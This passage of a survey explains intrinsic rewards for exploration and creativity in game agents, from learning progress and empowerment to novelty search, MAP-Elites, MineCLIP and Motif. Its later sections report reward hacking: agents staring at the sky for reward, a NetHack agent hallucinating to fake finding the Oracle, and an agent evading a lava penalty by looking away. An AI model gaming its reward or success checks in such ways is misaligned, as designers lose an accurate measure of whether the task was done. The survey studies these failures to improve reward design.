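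*Learning progress* rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error. Schmidhuber's compression progress is closely related. In the television example, the agent earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for its first improvement in predicting the cave, then 0.25 for the next, and should earn nothing for watching the television.

The problem returns if the agent is rewarded for the drop in error on the observation the predictor has just trained on. Suppose a pixel is randomly black or white and the predictor predicts 0.5. The pixel turns out white, and training moves the prediction to 0.6. The squared error for that white pixel falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent earns 0.09. If the next pixel is black, the prediction moves back down and the agent earns another reward, although the predictor has only adjusted to the latest random result. *Curiosity-Critic* reports that a one-step measure of this kind gave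 false rewards on noisy cells and could do worse than random exploration.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address this with a second network that learns how large the earlier predictor's error usually was in each situation:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\varepsilon^{\text{old}}\right] - \varepsilon^{\text{new}}$$

The first term is the second network's estimate, and $\varepsilon^{\text{new}}$ is the current predictor's error, both on a logarithmic scale. The comparison uses a typical past error, so one lucky or unlucky toss matters much less. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the ideal form of this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. In their experiments, agents using this reward explored more of a noisy three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using rival methods.

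Rewarding learning progress doesn't encourage an agent to explore things that are still too difficult for it. A complicated machine may earn the agent no reward at first, just like static, because the agent's predictions about it are not yet improving. An agent whose network forgets what it learned can also earn the same reward again by relearning it.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's choice of action can influence what happens next:

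$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

$I(S';A \mid s)$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, which is how many bits one can learn about the action from the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible next state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different next states.

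An agent in an open field that can step in four directions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. In a sealed hole, with no tools and nothing to interact with, every action leaves it in the same place, so it has 0 bits. The random television adds nothing, because no button affects the pixel. If a remote control could reliably select any of eight channels, it would provide 3 bits.

Empowerment suits sandbox games because tools and materials increase what an agent can do. It also discourages death, since a dead agent can't influence anything. But it rewards having options, whether or not the agent uses them, so an agent with a full inventory in a well-equipped workshop may have no reason to build anything or leave.

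Looking far enough ahead is also difficult because it takes so much computation. One step is often too short, since the benefit of a pickaxe may come much later. Crafter has 17 actions, so looking just five steps ahead involves 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible action sequences.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

All these rewards are guesses about what leads to good exploration. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested some of them against the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older. The players watched a short video about the controls, then had up to 20 minutes in a slightly simplified version of Crafter, with no on-screen score or stated goal.

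The researchers also trained three kinds of agent, with 13 agents per setting and a million steps each. The first kind received a novelty bonus based on random network distillation, which they treat as a reward inspired by information gain. The second received a reward for state entropy, and the third received the game's own reward for achievements and health. Agents that acted at random provided a baseline.

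Five scores measured exploration:

- **Mean achievement:** the average share of achievements a player unlocked in each episode.
- **Map coverage:** the average share of the map a player visited in each episode.
- **Overall achievement:** the share of achievements a player unlocked at least once across all episodes.
- **Breadth:** how much of the tree of achievements a player completed, working level by level and stopping at the first incomplete level.
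- **Depth:** how far down that tree the player's most advanced achievement was.

Adults scored higher on average than both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agent on all five measures, and higher than children on all but breadth. The agents trained on the game's reward outscored the intrinsically rewarded ones on most measures, and roughly matched adults on mean achievement, the measure closest to what they were trained for. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

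Lidayan and colleagues then calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's record. Players with higher entropy and empowerment did better on the achievement-based scores. Information gain was not consistently related to those scores, and it was the only quantity on which children equalled adults. The researchers measured it with the logarithm of how often a player had tried each action in each state, so a first try adds 0.69, a second 0.41 and a tenth 0.10. A player can therefore score well by trying every action in every state, even though most of those actions do nothing in Crafter.

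Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy might guide early exploration and empowerment might guide later exploration. They did not train an agent on empowerment, either alone or combined with entropy in this way.

Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals aloud, such as needing meat, also had higher mean achievement scores (a correlation of 0.8). There was no such relation for asking questions. The analysis was exploratory and covered only ten children, so this result is only a reason to investigate further.

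### What the correlations show about motives

People who made more progress in Crafter also experienced more varied states (entropy) and more control (empowerment). These correlations make both measures reasonable candidates for a reward, but they don't show that anyone was seeking either.

A player who only wanted a diamond would have to gather wood, make tools and mine stone, which would raise both quantities. Experience could also explain part of the pattern, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before. Those players may have known what to make and so done better on every measure.

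Some of the relation may come from the definitions. Lidayan and colleagues described a state by what the player was facing, what was in the inventory, and any increase in health, food, water or energy. Making a first pickaxe changes the inventory, so an achievement often creates a new state, which tends to raise entropy. New states can also raise total empowerment, because it is a sum over states. The researchers warn that their results are sensitive to how they represented states.

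An experiment could separate the motives by making them conflict. For example, players might choose between a door to constantly changing scenery that they cannot affect and a door to a plain room full of working levers. If they kept choosing the lever room, that would be much better evidence that they value control.

Even a quantity that tracks human exploration may make a poor reward. The agents trained for entropy scored lower on the researchers' measure of entropy than the other trained agents. Their reward used a more abstract representation of the game than that measure did, and the learning algorithm still had to find the behaviour that would earn the reward.

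### Curiosity as a way of finding useful experience

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, used curiosity to collect experience for another model to study. Their agents played Game Boy games in episodes of 30 steps and earned a reward for unfamiliar screens:

$$r_{\text{int}} = 1 - \max_i \operatorname{sim}(z, z_i)$$

Here $z$ is a compressed version of the current screen, each $z_i$ is one the agent has already seen, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures their similarity. If the closest earlier screen has a similarity of 0.9, the agent gets a reward of 0.1. A new line of dialogue changes only a small part of the screen, so the researchers trained some agents with an extra reward for new text.

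The memory of earlier screens was emptied at the start of each episode, and agents often settled on one route to a single rewarding event, such as entering a new area. To get more variety, the researchers trained agents in successive rounds and filled each new round's memory with everything agents had seen in earlier rounds. A vision-language model then used the most novel moments to write a guide to each game.

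The guides raised average completion of 500 short tasks in ten games only slightly, from 40.7% to 41.5%. Completion rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket, but fell by 29% and 25% relative to its earlier level in the two Deja Vu games. Two rival methods did worse on average, and one of them, in which the model practised tasks it had set itself, cut completion to 22.6%. Through curiosity, the model did discover real game mechanics, such as how to place bombs, but these discoveries did not reliably make it better at the games.

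### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can try many things without any exploration reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), argues that this variety is usually random. Raising the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choices are, makes its actions more varied but does not improve its predictions about the world.

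The researchers call a system "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the episode, chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and keeps the improvement after the text it is working from is gone. Open-ended curiosity also requires the system to choose what to investigate. Under this definition, Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stores pieces of code as reusable skills, is not curious, because it does not choose actions for what they would teach it about the game.

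One objection is that language models do improve their predictions as they read more observations. Amayuelas and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that the model does not choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that the improvement disappears when the text is removed. They propose tests that do not require looking inside the system. For instance, if two actions are equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and switching off its exploration signal should remove that preference.

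*GameBoyWorlds* gives an example of why the distinction matters. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, a well-documented game, a language-model agent decided to trigger a particular scene, which it evidently knew about from training. In Pokémon Brown, a little-documented fan-made game, the same agent never tried to leave the starting town in its first 100 steps and then got stuck in a loop. Competent play in a famous game such as Minecraft may therefore reveal little about how an agent explores.

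The definition is stricter than many designers need. An agent that follows visit counts would not qualify as curious, even if it explored the whole map, because it makes no predictions about its environment. This is acceptable if the designer cares about where the agent goes, but a designer who wants the agent to investigate how things work has a reason to use the stricter tests.

### Matching the reward to the game

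In a Minecraft-like world, counts of biomes, block types and crafted items are a sensible starting point because the game already records them and the designer can see exactly what earned each bonus. The other rewards are worth the extra effort when the designer cannot list in advance what the agent should find.

| Reward | Situation it suits | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | The designer can list the places, items or events that matter | Images rarely repeat, and a visit need not involve doing anything |
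| Prediction error | The agent sees images of a largely predictable game with many new scenes | The agent gets stuck on randomness, especially if it can trigger it |
| Random network distillation | Rewards are rare and events partly random, but the number of distinct scenes is limited | Endless new images trap the agent, and it may court danger |
| Information gain | The agent can test clear hypotheses about how the world works | Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, and trivial facts count too |
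| Learning progress | The world mixes noise with things the agent can learn | It is hard to measure, and things that are still too difficult earn nothing |
| Empowerment | The designer wants the agent to acquire tools and control | Looking far ahead is costly, and the agent may never use its options |

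## Rewarding variety across many behaviours

An agent that builds the same stone hut in every Minecraft biome has explored the map, but players would find its building repetitive. To encourage variety, a designer can compare whole behaviours, such as finished builds or complete games, and reward the agent for how much each differs from the rest. Some of these methods produce a collection of builds or policies instead of a single best one.

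### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe *novelty search*, a form of artificial evolution. An evolutionary method keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and makes slightly altered copies of the highest scorers. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. Novelty search replaces it with the average distance to the most similar behaviours found so far:

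$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate's behaviour, and $\mu_i$ is its $i$th nearest neighbour in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The search also compares the candidate with the current population, but the following example leaves out that comparison. The designer chooses $k$ and the distance measure.

Suppose one number describes each behaviour, the archive contains behaviours at 0, 1 and 10, and $k = 2$. A candidate at 5 is 4 away from the behaviour at 1 and 5 away from the next nearest, so it scores 4.5. A candidate at 0.5 is 0.5 away from both 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. Once the candidate at 5 joins the archive, a copy of it scores only (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A candidate at 100 would now score (90 + 95)/2 = 92.5, so the method strongly favours extreme behaviours if the world allows them.

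### How a goal can block the way to itself

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. One version gave a robot a higher score for finishing closer to the goal, measured in a straight line. The novelty version rewarded it for finishing somewhere new. The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the robot had to pass through areas with low distance scores to get there.

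Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs. Evolution towards the goal solved it in only 3, about the same as choosing parents at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search and evolution towards the goal both always solved the easier maze, but evolution towards the goal needed about three times as many trials. Two-legged robots evolved with novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved towards the goal.

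Lehman and Stanley explain these results using the idea of *stepping stones*, the intermediate behaviours from which a solution can develop. An objective rewards a stepping stone only if it resembles the goal. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, in which a person has to push their fingers further in before they can pull them out. A walking robot may likewise need to discover a swinging motion that at first makes it fall over sooner. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its score is for guiding the search.

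The maze result depends partly on how the researchers described behaviour. They used the robot's final position because the task was to reach a certain place, so the novelty score drew on some knowledge of the task. When they used only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The objective was also crude. Distance along the corridors would not have led robots into dead ends, although a designer would have to know the route to measure it. The experiment shows only that some plausible objectives are worse than none.

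### MAP-Elites

Novelty search gives no credit for doing something well. *Quality-diversity* methods keep the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out as follows:

1. Choose a measure of quality and a few features, called *behaviour descriptors*. Divide each feature into ranges, so that the combinations form a grid of cells.
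2. Generate some random solutions and measure their quality and features. Put each one in its cell, keeping only the best if several belong there.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, and make an altered copy of the solution in it.
4. Measure the copy. If its cell is empty or contains something worse, put the copy there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the computing budget runs out.

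For chess programs, Mouret and Clune suggest using the percentage of games won as the measure of quality, and aggressiveness and speed of play as descriptors. The search would then look for the best program of each kind, such as slow and aggressive or fast and cautious. An altered copy of a solution can also land in a different cell from its parent, so a good solution of one kind can come from a solution of another kind.

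The descriptors decide which solutions compete. Suppose players have rated five Minecraft builds out of 10:

| Build | Height | Material | Roof | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Tall | Stone | Flat | 1 |
| Tower | Tall | Stone | Flat | 7 |
| Cottage | Low | Stone | Pitched | 6 |
| Barn | Tall | Wood | Pitched | 5 |
| House with a boat for a roof | Tall | Wood | Boat | 9 |

If the descriptors are height and material, the barn shares a cell with the boat-roofed house and loses to it, but if they are roof and material, it has its own cell and stays. The cube loses to the tower either way. If the only descriptor is the exact number of blocks, the agent can fill hundreds of cells with cubes that differ by one block each.

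More descriptors allow finer distinctions, but the grid grows quickly. With ten ranges per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many quality measurements. This is a serious limitation if each measurement is a player's opinion of a house. Measuring quality automatically takes much less effort, and researchers have used MAP-Elites with automatic measurements to generate game goals written as short programs.

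### Skills that an observer can tell apart

A designer can avoid choosing descriptors by training a network to recognise differences. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call their version DIAYN, after the title. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random label $z$, and its behaviour under that label is a *skill*. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses the label. The agent's reward is

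$$r_z(s) = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct label and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely labels, an agent whose skills all look the same earns $\ln 0.125 - \ln 0.125 = 0$. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the right label, the agent earns 1.97. The maximum is $\ln 8$, about 2.08.

With no goal other than variety, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along various curves.

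Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference is enough to tell two skills apart, so they also rewarded the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. Nearly identical skills become hard to distinguish when the agent moves unpredictably. However, a Minecraft agent could satisfy both requirements by sealing itself in one of eight holes, chosen by its skill label, and pressing keys at random without breaking the walls. The discriminator would tell the holes apart, and the agent would receive nearly the full reward for eight skills that accomplish nothing.

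Other researchers have seen similar failures in simulated robots. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) warns that an agent may signal its label by lifting part of its body 9 cm or 10 cm, a difference the discriminator can detect but a human viewer barely notices. The paper's remedy is to add noise to the discriminator's input. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained the ant with a version of DIAYN that used continuous labels, and the ant learned only to hold different poses on the spot.

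Park and colleagues instead reward the agent for moving a long way through the space of possible states, in a direction set by the label:

$$r_z = \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)\cdot z$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned summary of the state. The method keeps two summaries no further apart than their states, so the agent cannot earn a large reward from a tiny movement. A simulated ant trained this way learned to travel in many directions.

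An agent rewarded for the distance it travels through the space of states may also settle for changing whatever is easiest to change. A robot can travel a long way by waving its arm without touching the object in front of it, and a Minecraft agent would probably walk a lot and build little. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) identifies this problem and gives more weight to changes that are hard to achieve. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) uses language to define which differences matter, and a designer could also ask people which builds look alike. Using language or human judgements means someone again has to choose which differences matter, which the discriminator was meant to avoid.

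### A varied team of chess players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested whether variety could help AlphaZero, which had learned chess from wins, draws and losses alone. They trained a team of ten players that shared one neural network. A label told the network which player it was, much as in DIAYN, but the researchers measured difference by where each player's pieces tended to stand. Player $i$ received the diversity reward

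$$r_d^i(s,a) = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i - \psi^j)$$

Here, $\phi(s,a)$ describes the board after a move, $\psi^i$ is the average board in player $i$'s games, and $j$ is the player most similar to $i$. The last part of the formula is large when the board looks more like $i$'s usual games than $j$'s. The bracket determines whether this is rewarded or penalised, depending on how far apart the players are compared with a chosen distance $\ell_0$. At half that distance, the bracket equals 0.875, which pushes the players apart. At $\ell_0$ it is 0, so they can concentrate on winning. At one and a half times $\ell_0$ it is −2.375, which pulls them together.

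Most players received a weighted mix of this reward and the result of the game. Player 0 received only the result, so the team always had one member trained purely to win.

The players developed different pawn structures and castled at different times. Across 3,233 standard openings, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched as much as they had in training, and 1.65 when they searched much more deeply. Stronger play seems to leave less room for variety in chess, although the researchers also suggest that the players' diversity may have been fitted to the amount of search used in training.

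Zahavy and colleagues then tried puzzles that are hard for chess programs. A smaller version of ordinary AlphaZero solved 11.76% of one set and 3.64% of another, which included positions by the physicist Roger Penrose. After practising from the Penrose set's starting positions without seeing the solutions, it solved 96.23% of that set. The positions were therefore within its abilities but too unlike its usual games. Players that seek out different games should find fewer positions unfamiliar.

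In the full-size experiment, the researchers used a rule to pick one player's answer based on the players' own estimates, without knowing the solution. On 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, the team solved 9.16% more puzzles this way than player 0 did alone. The gain was 15.79% when a puzzle counted as solved if any player found the answer, so the team often had a right answer that the rule failed to pick. On the Penrose set, the team did no better with the rule than player 0 did alone.

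In matches against ordinary AlphaZero, player 0 was about 30 points stronger on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points, or a score of about 57%. The researchers chose players using the results of many other games from the same opening, so a team without such results could not expect the full benefit. Ordinary AlphaZero agents from separate training runs also solved more puzzles as a group than one did alone, so some of the gain comes from simply having several players. But separate runs multiply the amount of training, whereas the varied team played no more training games than a single AlphaZero.

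### Creative chess puzzles

Several of the same researchers later trained a model to compose puzzles in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025). The model received a reward of 1 for a puzzle with a single, counter-intuitive solution, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one. The researchers measured counter-intuitiveness by how much a chess engine's assessment changed when it searched more deeply.

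With this reward alone, the model soon produced the same high-scoring puzzle over and over, even with a standard bonus for randomness. The researchers then added novelty filters, which rewarded a good puzzle only if its position and solution differed enough from those of other good puzzles. The model also raised its reward by adding extra pieces, such as a second white queen, and the researchers had to remove the reward for such positions.

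After training, 2.5% of the model's positions were counter-intuitive puzzles, up from 0.22% and slightly above the 2.1% in the human-made data it had learned from. Human experts rated a selection of its puzzles as more creative and enjoyable than puzzles composed for books. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), a review of the selected puzzles, reports that very strong players often disagreed about how creative a puzzle was. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the selection as a whole is creative than that any single puzzle is.

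### Scoring several attempts together

The same collapse into repetition occurs when a designer starts with a model trained on varied human play and then trains it for success. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, address it by scoring a set of attempts together:

$$f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\right) d(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)$$

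$R(\tau_i)$ is the success of attempt $i$ and $d$ is the diversity of the set, both between 0 and 1. In the experiments, $n$ was 4 and $d$ was the share of distinct attempts, or 0 if all were the same.

Four successes by the same route score 0, because a success rate of 1 is multiplied by a variety of 0. Four successes by four different routes score 1, and two successes and two failures by four different routes score 0.5. Four different failures score 0, so an agent can't make up for failure with variety. Every attempt in a set receives the same credit, so a failed attempt at something new can still become more likely.

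Hamid and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Two attempts counted as different if they passed through different sets of rooms. The new method succeeded in 80.2% of attempts to reach an object and 63.2% of attempts to pick one up, compared with 73.4% and 56.0% for the best competing method. The best competing method did slightly better on two of the five kinds of task, but the new method did better on all five when the agents started in unfamiliar positions.

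The benefit of training on sets was clearer when agents had repeated attempts. Agents trained by the rival methods solved few additional layouts after about 20 attempts, while agents trained on sets kept solving more until about 80. In another task, a model had to name triangles in a hidden network of points. Ordinary training made more of its answers valid but fewer of them original. Compared with ordinary training, training on sets produced slightly fewer valid answers but more original ones.

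The diversity measure is still easy to exploit. Suppose four identical attempts each earn 0.9, so the set scores 0. If one attempt takes a pointless detour through another room and its reward drops to 0.85, half the attempts count as distinct and the set scores about 0.44. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that a good diversity measure can be hard to design. Their method also requires restarting the agent from the same situation several times, which a designer who controls a Minecraft server could do with saved worlds.

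### Whether variety is worth rewarding

The main objection to all these methods is that variety is easy to produce and most new things are worthless. If each of 1,000 cells in a Minecraft build is filled at random with one of 16 kinds of block, two such builds differ in about 938 cells on average. A novelty search that counted differing blocks could therefore produce random builds forever, each scoring far higher than a good house with a redesigned roof.

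Lehman and Stanley reply that the world usually limits what an agent can do. A robot that has tried every way of falling over has to stay upright to do anything new. The archive also records behaviours instead of plans, so thousands of plans that end in the same place count as one behaviour.

Their own experiments show how much this reply depends on the environment. When they removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could wander into endless empty space and finish somewhere new each time. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, although evolution towards the goal solved it in only 2. A Minecraft agent that can place any block anywhere faces much the same problem. Lehman and Stanley also concede that people may find a new behaviour dull even when it is complex, such as a robot crossing the whole maze to stop very close to where another one did.

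A better reply is to reward novelty only when a behaviour meets some minimum standard. Lehman and Stanley propose this themselves, comparing it to natural evolution, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. The chess-puzzle filters did much the same, and the results were better than either repetition or random variety. In Minecraft, a build might have to stand up, have an entrance and keep out monsters before its novelty counts. These requirements would exclude almost every jumble of blocks, but also some early stepping stones, such as a promising roof with no walls.

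The objection therefore holds against rewarding creative building for variety alone, but not against combining variety with a test of value. That test is unusually easy in chess, where an engine can check whether a puzzle has exactly one solution, but no comparable engine exists for judging houses.

A person can judge which behaviours are interesting. To solve a deceptive maze, Woolley and Stanley combined novelty search with a human user who picked out interesting behaviours on a screen. A player could choose among houses in the same way, but could review only a small share of what the search produces. Novelty search alone, for example, needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve Lehman and Stanley's harder maze.

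## Scoring creative results with formulas and pretrained models

To reward every house an agent builds, a designer needs an automatic way to score houses. The score can come from a formula for the qualities that matter or from a model pretrained on large amounts of human text, images or video. Many systems use both.

### Turning a phrase into a reward

Fan and colleagues could not write success functions for their creative Minecraft tasks, so in 2022 they trained MineCLIP, a model that measures how well a short video matches a phrase. For training, they paired each of 640,000 clips from YouTube videos of Minecraft with what the player was saying at the time. MineCLIP learned to score real pairs high and mismatched pairs low.

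During play, MineCLIP compares the agent's latest 16 frames with the task phrase, such as "dig a hole", and with phrases for other activities. It then estimates the probability $P_t$ that the task phrase is the one that fits. The simplest reward is

$$r_t = \max\left(P_t - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of phrases and $1/N$ is the probability of a random guess. With four phrases and a probability of 0.85, the agent earns 0.60 at that step.

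This worked well for tasks involving animals and monsters, which move around. It worked badly for fixed objects. An agent looking for a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, could stand at a distance and stare at it, and 100 steps of staring at 0.60 each would earn 60. For their four creative tasks, Fan and colleagues therefore rewarded the change in probability:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

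A rise from 0.25 to 0.85 now earns a reward of 0.60 once, and the agent gets nothing more for continuing to look. Looking away and back adds nothing either, because the loss from looking away cancels the gain from looking back.

The reward was also less reliable when the agent's camera jerked, because MineCLIP had learned from YouTube videos in which players move smoothly. The researchers added a penalty for sudden changes of action to make the agent's video more like those.

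On eight tasks with a known success condition, agents received MineCLIP's reward plus a reward for success. They did about as well overall as agents trained on hand-written rewards, but the results varied a lot by task. The MineCLIP agents milked a cow in 64.5% of episodes, compared with 62.8% for agents trained on the hand-written reward, and sheared a sheep in 12.1%, compared with 52.3%. On the creative tasks, MineCLIP supplied the only reward, and the reported success rates were 91.6% for digging a hole and 97.6% for laying carpet.

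### Using the same model as reward and judge

The researchers also used MineCLIP to calculate those last two success rates, counting an episode as a success if its average MineCLIP score was above a threshold.

For each creative task, human judges collected 100 successful and 100 failed recordings, and MineCLIP's classifications matched theirs almost perfectly. Its F1 scores, which fall when a test misses successes or passes failures, were between 97 and 100 out of 100. But an agent trained on MineCLIP's reward will learn to do whatever raises that reward, including exploiting mistakes that may not appear in the 200 recordings. Because MineCLIP also measures success, exploiting such a mistake raises both the reward and the measured success rate, so the designer sees only an improvement.

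The agreement was weaker for construction. On clips from YouTube, Fan and colleagues report F1 scores of 91.4 for "build a fence", 78.7 for "build a farm" and 63.7 for "build a house". If half the clips show a success, labelling every clip a success scores 66.7. MineCLIP is therefore a poor way to tell whether an agent has built a house, let alone a good one.

In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found an agent exploiting one of MineCLIP's mistakes. They had used the released model to train the agent to hunt a chicken. The agent tended to keep looking at the sky, which evidently earned a high reward, and it never killed a chicken in the evaluation. They blame the YouTube training data, in which players often talk about one thing while the screen shows another.

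The CLIP4MC model was trained on cleaner data, and to give higher scores when the target looks larger on the screen, as a proxy for how close the agent is. Agents trained with it killed the chicken in 26.1% of episodes. They succeeded at hunting pigs 30.6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for agents trained with the original MineCLIP.

The researchers could measure this improvement because the game records kills. In an appendix, they tested "dig a hole", which the game doesn't record, and scored 100 episodes from each agent with the original MineCLIP. The agent trained on MineCLIP's reward scored higher than the one trained on CLIP4MC's, and both scored higher than random actions. Jiang and colleagues expected this order because the MineCLIP agent had trained on the same score used for the comparison. The results suggest that CLIP4MC's reward teaches an agent something related to digging,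 but they can't show which agent digs better holes. Counting the blocks each agent removed below ground level would have been a simple independent check.

### Learning a reward from a language model's comparisons

MineCLIP needs the name of an activity. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model's general sense of what is good for a player. They worked with NetHack, a game in which the player explores a newly generated dungeon full of monsters. The game often describes events in short messages such as "The door opens." Their method has four steps:

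1. Collect messages from games played by agents at different stages of training.
2. Show a language model 500,000 pairs of messages. For each pair, ask it to pick the better one or neither. The researchers used Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023.
3. Train a small reward model to predict those choices.
4. Train the agent on the reward model's scores.

In the third step, the reward model gives each message $m$ a number $r(m)$, chosen so that the difference between two numbers predicts the language model's preference:

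$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If an opening door has a value of 2 and bumping into a wall has a value of 0, the predicted chance that the language model prefers the door is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. The agent then receives

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

for any message whose value is above a threshold, and 0 for the rest. $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and $\beta$ sets how quickly repeats lose value. As with a visit bonus, the agent therefore gains little by opening and closing the same door.

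An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. The score-trained agent rushed downstairs to collect points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent killed more monsters, lived longer and was less likely to kill its own pet. Combining the two rewards gave the highest score.

Klissarov and colleagues think part of the advantage comes from timing. A novelty bonus rewards the agent after it reaches a new room, while the language model already rates the message about the door leading there highly. The prompt also helped, because it mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and descending as ways to score. The agent did well without these hints, but they raised its score considerably.

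A designer can change the style of play by changing the prompt. Compared with a prompt that gave no preference, one favouring gold led to 106% more gold, and one favouring combat led to 150% more kills. A prompt favouring descent had a smaller effect, 17%.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues also combined Motif's reward with a task reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

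The researchers saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game, so the agent stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked the task then recorded a success.

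The researchers call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour can produce a hack when combined. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. When the rewards were combined, Motif's reward taught the agent to survive long enough to discover the trick, and the task reward gave it 50 points for using it.

The fault was in the program that checked for the Oracle. With a corrected version that ignored successes during hallucination, Motif still performed well, though it succeeded less often. But the prompt also affected the agent's behavior in a way that no designer could have predicted by reading it. When the researchers reworded it without really changing its meaning, the agent stopped using the hallucination trick and went down to look for the Oracle.

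The researchers found that larger versions of Llama 2, now an old model, gave more useful rewards, so current models would probably do better still. But a stronger model would still need suitable descriptions. NetHack reports many important events in text, while Minecraft prints no message when someone finishes an attractive roof. A designer would have to add a program that describes builds, and the language model could reward only what the descriptions mention.

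### Letting a language model write the reward

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward as a short computer program, which a designer can read and correct more easily than the preferences inside a reward model's network. In three separate roles, GPT-4 writes the program, checks it for errors, and studies the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes to suggest improvements. The agent then trains on the revised program.

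GPT-4 does not choose the size of the rewards. The program produces a signal for success or death, called *sparse*, and a signal for progress, called *dense*, and only their signs count:

$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

An agent that moves closer to a tree earns 0.1, and one that reaches the tree on that step earns 1.1.

In a search for diamonds, the program went through three revisions:

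1. The first version rewarded movement, and the agent moved back and forth on the spot. GPT-4 changed the program to favour places the agent had not visited.
2. The agent then died in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view.
3. The agent avoided the penalty by looking up or down, which stopped it from exploring. GPT-4 restricted the camera angle, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and continue its search.

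Li and colleagues compared the result with other rewards on three tasks. All the agents that learned from rewards started from a model trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which they succeeded.

| Training | Diamond ore | Tree | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| Reward for success only | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Curiosity | 39.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
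| MineCLIP | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

Studying failures mattered more than checking the code. The success rate for diamonds was 40.5% without the role that studies failures and 43.1% without the role that checks the code.

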